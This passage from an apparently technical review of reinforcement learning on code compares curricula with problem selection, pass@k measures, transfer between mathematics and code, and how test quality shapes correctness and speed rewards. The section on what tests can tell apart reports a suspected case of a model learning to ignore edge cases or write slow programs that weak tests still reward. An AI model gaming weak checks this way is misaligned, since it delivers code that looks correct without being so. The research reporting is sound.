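The model may also have learned little from the last stage because the problems were too hard. Before the rewriting, all 16 attempts failed on 69.5% of the training problems, and rewriting made about 35% of those solvable. About 45% of the set therefore remained unsolved, enough to fill the last of three equal stages. These problems all had a pass rate of zero over 16 attempts, so pass rates could not rank them by difficulty either.

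*TAROT* (Park, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) kept the problems the same and changed the order of the tests. It gave each of about 15,000 Python problems four levels of tests, from basic to edge cases, and rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed at the levels in use. If a problem asked for the number of pairs in a list that meet some condition, an early stage might use only short lists, so a correct but slow program would earn full reward until a later stage used long ones.

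The experiments covered models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Among the general Qwen2.5 models, the smallest did best when training emphasised basic tests, and the 7-billion-parameter model did best with complex ones. A 3-billion-parameter version specialised for code also did better with complex tests. Some of the schedules changed both when each level of test appeared and how much reward it earned, so the differences could come from emphasising certain tests rather than from their order.

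Curricula also had no consistent advantage over random order on tasks designed so that hard problems combine simpler steps, where practice on easy problems should help most. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared the two on artificial deductive reasoning problems with the same training budget, using several model families and both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Separating order from selection

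Most of the gains reported for curricula on code could come from the selection of problems rather than their order. The results of Sancaktar and colleagues suggest this, since the choice of difficulty band mattered and schedules that changed the order also changed the mix of problems. The best evidence that order matters for code is the 60% mixture of Yin and colleagues, but that result comes from one small model.

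Experiments on other kinds of training have separated the effect of order from that of selection. In *Level Up*, Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics and another model on chess. They selected problems that weaker models in a series failed and all the stronger ones solved, then trained on the same pool in ascending, random and descending order of difficulty. Ascending order did best in both domains. This benefit cannot come from making rewards easier to reach, the main argument for curricula in reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning shows the model the right answer every time.

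*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), a study of pretraining, took the data from three curriculum runs up to the point where each model performed best, shuffled it and trained again. Training on the shuffled data worked better than training on a random sample of the full collection, so selection helped, but training in the original order worked better still. This comparison somewhat favours the curriculum, because the researchers chose the three settings and the stopping points by how well the curriculum runs had done.

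A similar control would work for reinforcement learning on code. The developer would fix how many times each problem appears, then train copies of the same model with the problems in ascending, descending and shuffled order. Group size, response limit, temperature and the number of updates would have to match across runs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, should stay constant, or late problems would count for less. Dynamic sampling would have to be off, because it would discard different groups in each run, and the runs would then differ in which problems they trained on as well as in their order.

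To test whether a pass-rate window helps through selection or order, the developer could record every problem that one run uses and train a fresh copy of the model on the same list in shuffled order. If the copy did as well, the benefit came from the selection. Each order would need several runs. In the repeated runs by Yin and colleagues, the standard deviation was about 0.26 points. With that much variation, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so a real effect of half a point would probably be visible. Hard-first training would need more runs because its results vary so much.

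## How the mix of problems changes what the model learns

A model's benchmark score may rise because it solves new problems or because it more reliably solves those it already solved some of the time, so you can't tell from the score alone what it learned from its training problems. Training on contest problems may also affect how well the model does mathematics and repairs software, and how fast the programs it writes run.

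### New abilities or more reliable ones

Pass@k with a large k gives a better idea than pass@1 of which problems the model can solve at all. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first in 20% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 80% and never solves the second. The average scores are:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
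| Before training | 11% | 49% | 96% |
| After training | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Pass@1 nearly quadruples even though the model can no longer solve one of the problems. Only the score for 128 attempts reveals the loss.

In the coding stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues raised their 106-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench by 7.3 points, but its pass@8 by only 2.3. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from more reliably solving problems the model could already solve in some of its attempts. Better formatting can't explain much of it, because 98% to 100% of the responses had the right format when the stage began.

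The small rise in pass@8 does not prove that the model gained new abilities. If a problem's pass rate rises from 5% to 10%, its pass@8 rises from 34% to 57%, even though the model could already solve it sometimes. The scores also reflect more than the mix of problems, because Chang and colleagues doubled the response limit in the same stage and kept the version with the best LiveCodeBench score. They did not train a second copy on a different mix for comparison.

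Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what the base model can already do. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, using several model families and training methods. The trained models did better when allowed only a few attempts per problem, but the base models equalled or overtook them when allowed many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what the trained one can solve.

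The way GRPO works gives some reason to expect that the mix of problems affects what the model learns. GRPO can reinforce a correct program only after the policy has written one. When an update makes one successful method more common, it makes other methods rarer, and one of those may have been the only way to solve some other problem.

Weak tests can distort pass@k comparisons on code when k is large. If each wrong program has an independent 2% chance of passing, a model that can't solve a problem still has a 92% chance of appearing to solve it within 128 attempts. This could hide a real difference between two models.

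Chen and colleagues got a different result in the AceReason-Nemotron project, where they trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics and then on code. They gave the 7-billion-parameter model 1,024 attempts at each problem in a recent part of LiveCodeBench, which they chose partly for its strong tests. The trained model led its starting model by about 10 percentage points at every number of attempts, k, from 1 to 1,024. If training had only made existing abilities more reliable, the gap should have narrowed as k grew.

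The trained model also solved problems that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts, 30 in one part of LiveCodeBench and 23 in another. The starting model could probably have solved some of these with more attempts, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails 64 times in a row 53% of the time. The constant gap between the two models up to 1,024 attempts is stronger evidence that training extended what the model could solve. That gap can't be attributed to particular training problems, because the model had trained on both subjects and with increasingly long responses.

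Sharpening might also affect some parts of a response more than others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the average negative log-likelihood of the tokens the model produced during reinforcement learning. This value is lower when the model is more certain of its choices, and it fell from 0.25 to 0.06 for final answers but rose from 0.63 to 0.69 for reasoning. By this measure, the model became much more certain about what to submit without its reasoning becoming more uniform.

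### Programs the starting model never writes

This argument is hard to settle with contest problems, because the starting model may have seen similar solutions in pretraining. Sun, Cao and colleagues therefore invented a small programming language for *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), based on Manufactoria, a puzzle game from 2010. Each program routes robots that carry a strip of coloured tape. One kind of instruction removes the first colour and chooses a route based on it, and another adds a colour to the end. The program must accept the robots whose tape meets some condition and reject the others.

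In one family of puzzles, the tape must contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. If it attempted all 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times, so its average pass rate was probably below about 1 in 4,000.

Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, as the sharpening argument predicts. Sun and colleagues then rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed. This reward soon stopped rising, and almost no programs passed every test. When they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, however, the policy began to learn. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed suddenly to nearly 100%.

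The researchers also got past the plateau by changing the problems. They first trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two families that were about equally hard. In one family, the program had to recognise repeated colour patterns, and in the other it had to read the colours as the digits of a binary number and check whether the number was large enough. The model learned to solve nearly all of the target family after training on the pattern puzzles, but its pass rate stayed low after training on the number puzzles.

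The two runs differed mainly in the family of problems used in the middle stage, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the problem mix. It suggests that easier problems help most when they require the same kind of method as the harder ones, a similarity that a filter based only on pass rates cannot detect.

These experiments are a counterexample to the claim that a model can learn only what it could already do, but they don't show that an ordinary contest set would have the same effect. The target family had 742 training puzzles that shared one idea, so a single discovery helped with all of them. At 48 puzzles per step, the model saw each one about 29 times during the 450-step plateau. In the coding stage of Rufus-Air, by comparison, the policy attempted only about 12% of its problems. Sun and colleagues also note that a large mixed set rarely returns to any one hard problem.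 On another, harder family of puzzles, the model never wrote a fully correct program, even with partial credit.

### Transfer between subjects

Sun and colleagues also tested how far a skill extends beyond the training problems. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside a box. The training set had 1,000 basic problems from each of six families, with features such as a rotating box, a moving box or gravity.

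After training, the model solved 70% to 85% of new basic problems, 50% to 75% of slightly harder ones and fewer than 10% of the hard ones. It also solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two features it had practised only separately, up from almost none before training. It still failed nearly all the problems that call for a different approach, in which special starting positions make the motion repeat perfectly. The model could therefore combine what it had learned, but it did not find new methods.

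Transfer also occurs between mathematics and code. Chen and colleagues tested their AceReason-Nemotron models on both subjects after each stage of training:

| Model and training so far | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, starting model | 55.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| 7B, mathematics | 65.9 | 52.5 | 44.4 | 37.6 |
| 7B, mathematics, then code | 66.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 44.1 |
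| 14B, starting model | 69.7 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 47.9 |
| 14B, mathematics | 76.6 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 50.9 |
| 14B, mathematics, then code | 75.7 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 54.9 |

Training on mathematics alone raised the coding scores by 3.0 to 6.8 points. This gain does not necessarily come from mathematical knowledge, because the limit on response length also rose during that stage. In the 500 steps after the limit first rose, the 7-billion-parameter model's average response grew from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens, so it may have learned to reason for longer on any kind of problem.

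The code stage changed the mathematics scores by at most one point in either direction. It came after a long mathematics stage, so there may have been less left to gain from general improvements in reasoning.

DeepCoder provides a test without that earlier stage, because Luo and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter starting model only on code. They report that the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 69.7% to 73.8%. Chen and colleagues measured only 71.0% for DeepCoder with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response, and a rise of 1.3 points could be due to chance. On AIME 2025, they measured 56.1% for DeepCoder and 50.2% for the starting model, a gain of nearly six points, or about two of the 30 problems. This gain makes some transfer from code to mathematics more plausible, though it comes from a single training run.

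Training on one subject may also make a model worse at another. Rufus-Air's score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, fell from 73.5% before its coding stage to 67.9% after it, cancelling the gain from the earlier stage on mathematics, science and puzzles. The two scores come from separate comparisons in the report by Chang and colleagues, so differences in testing could account for part of the drop. The model's AIME 2025 score barely changed, from 88.0% to 87.6%. Chang and colleagues point out that training on verifiable problems first does not protect the gains from that training, since every later stage changes the same parameters.

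Beam is a much larger model, with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for each token. Reflection narrowed the mix twice during its training run, using only mathematics, science and contest programming from 26% to 52% of the run, and only software engineering from 52% to 65%. Reflection reports that software engineering scores held steady in the first period and that science and coding scores did not fall in the second.

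This is good evidence that the model did not quickly forget the subjects left out. It is weaker evidence that training on contest problems helps with software repair, because repair showed no clear improvement over a quarter of the run. The model's score on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, rose from 50.1% to 57.9% before it had trained on any search tasks. But the rise spanned both narrow periods and part of a third period, so it can't be attributed to any one subject. Reflection did not train a parallel copy on a constant mix, which would have separated the effect of the subjects from that of further training.

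### What the tests can tell apart

The policy can learn to prefer one program over another only if the two earn different rewards. Chen and colleagues showed this by adding flawed problems to the training set for AceReason-Nemotron. When they added problems with tests that might reject correct programs, the model stopped improving at a lower level. When they added problems with weak tests, accuracy on new problems suddenly fell partway through training. They suspect the model had learned to ignore edge cases or write slow programs. Both experiments changed the set of problems as well as the quality of the tests, so the tests may not explain the whole effect.

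The same applies to the speed of correct programs. *RLPF* (2026) observes that most reinforcement learning on code rewards only correctness, which does not teach a model to prefer the faster of two correct programs. Adding a reward for speed may not help if the tests are too small. If the longest list in pair counting has 1,000 numbers, both the slow program and the fast one finish in under a thousandth of a second, and random delays on the machine determine which one appears faster.

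Chambon and colleagues found that human solutions took an average of 0.088 seconds on the original CodeContests tests. These tests separated fast solutions from slow ones on at most 3.8% of the problems. They added 352,740 tests with large inputs, which raised that share to 48.2% and left 1,302 suitable problems, 1,000 for training and 302 for testing.

The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did after 10,000 steps with different tests and rewards. The last three columns count a program only if it is correct and ranks among the fastest 50%, 30% or 10% of human solutions.

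| Tests in training | Reward | Correct | Fastest half | Fastest 30% | Fastest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Pass or fail | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| Original | More for faster programs | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.3% | 2.3% |
| With large inputs | Pass or fail | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% | 2.7% |
| With large inputs | More for faster programs | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% | 3.6% |
| With large inputs | Pass or fail, 2-second limit | 46.6% | 22.1% | 10.6% | 3.4% |
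| With large inputs | Pass or fail, half-second limit | 47.3% | 29.4% | 17.5% | 5.5% |
| With large inputs | Pass only if among the fastest 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% | 6.0% |

Large inputs alone helped only a little, and so did giving higher rewards to faster programs. The model's programs became much faster when the reward also clearly separated fast programs from slow ones. The two rows with time limits show this well because they differ only in the limit. If one correct program takes 0.3 seconds and another takes 1 second, both pass under a two-second limit, so training doesn't favor the first. Under a half-second limit, only the first passes.

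A time limit can also be too strict. Chambon and colleagues based the limit for each test on the times of human solutions, but they stopped these runs after 5,000 steps because so many groups had zero variance. At that point, the models wrote correct programs in 31% to 36% of attempts, compared with 41% to 43% in two other runs.

To test the choice of problems separately, the researchers kept the reward for ranking among the fastest 30% but replaced the training problems with ones whose tests did not separate fast programs from slow ones. After 5,000 steps, this lowered the score for the fastest 30% by 43.5% and the score for the fastest 10% by half. Because the reward and the model were the same, this comparison isolates the effect of the problem set better than most, though the two sets may also have differed in topic or difficulty. The model still learned to write some fast programs, so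 tests that separate running times help greatly but are not necessary.

The results held for larger models. With the 32-billion-parameter CWM model, rewarding only programs among the fastest 30% raised the score for the fastest half from 30.7% to 50.4%, while the share of correct programs stayed near 70%. On LiveCodeBench, which the researchers had not used for training, the speed-trained versions won up to 83% of speed comparisons, excluding ties, against the version trained only for correctness.

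Chambon and colleagues also consider whether the smaller model learned new ways to write fast programs or just used familiar ones more often. With ten attempts, its chance of writing at least one program among the fastest 10% rose from 7.4% to 18.6%. They take this as a sign of new behaviour, but ten attempts are too few to rule out that the model just used familiar methods more often. A method it used once in 100 attempts before training would usually not appear in ten.

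### Topics, answer formats and languages

Chen and colleagues broke down their LiveCodeBench results by topic, using LeetCode's own labels and a language model's labels for AtCoder problems. Training on mathematics improved results on every topic, especially counting and combinatorics. Training on code then brought further large gains in simulation, strings and graphs, where careful implementation matters more. The researchers did not change the balance of topics within the coding set, so their experiment doesn't show what a model loses when developers drop geometry or constructive problems because they are hard to grade.

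Sancaktar and colleagues provide a little more evidence on the form of the task. Their mix of four task types raised pass@10 on LiveCodeBench but not pass@1. They kept the number of problems fixed, so their experiment tests variety more directly than adding new data would.

Problems usually ask for either a named function or a program that reads standard input, and the effect of this choice is harder to assess. Rufus-Air was trained on both, but Chang and colleagues report only a combined score and no run with a different mix of the two. The effect of adding a second programming language is also unclear. Beam was trained on C++ as well as Python, unlike Rufus-Air, but the models differ in so many other ways that comparing their scores would show almost nothing about what adding C++ does.
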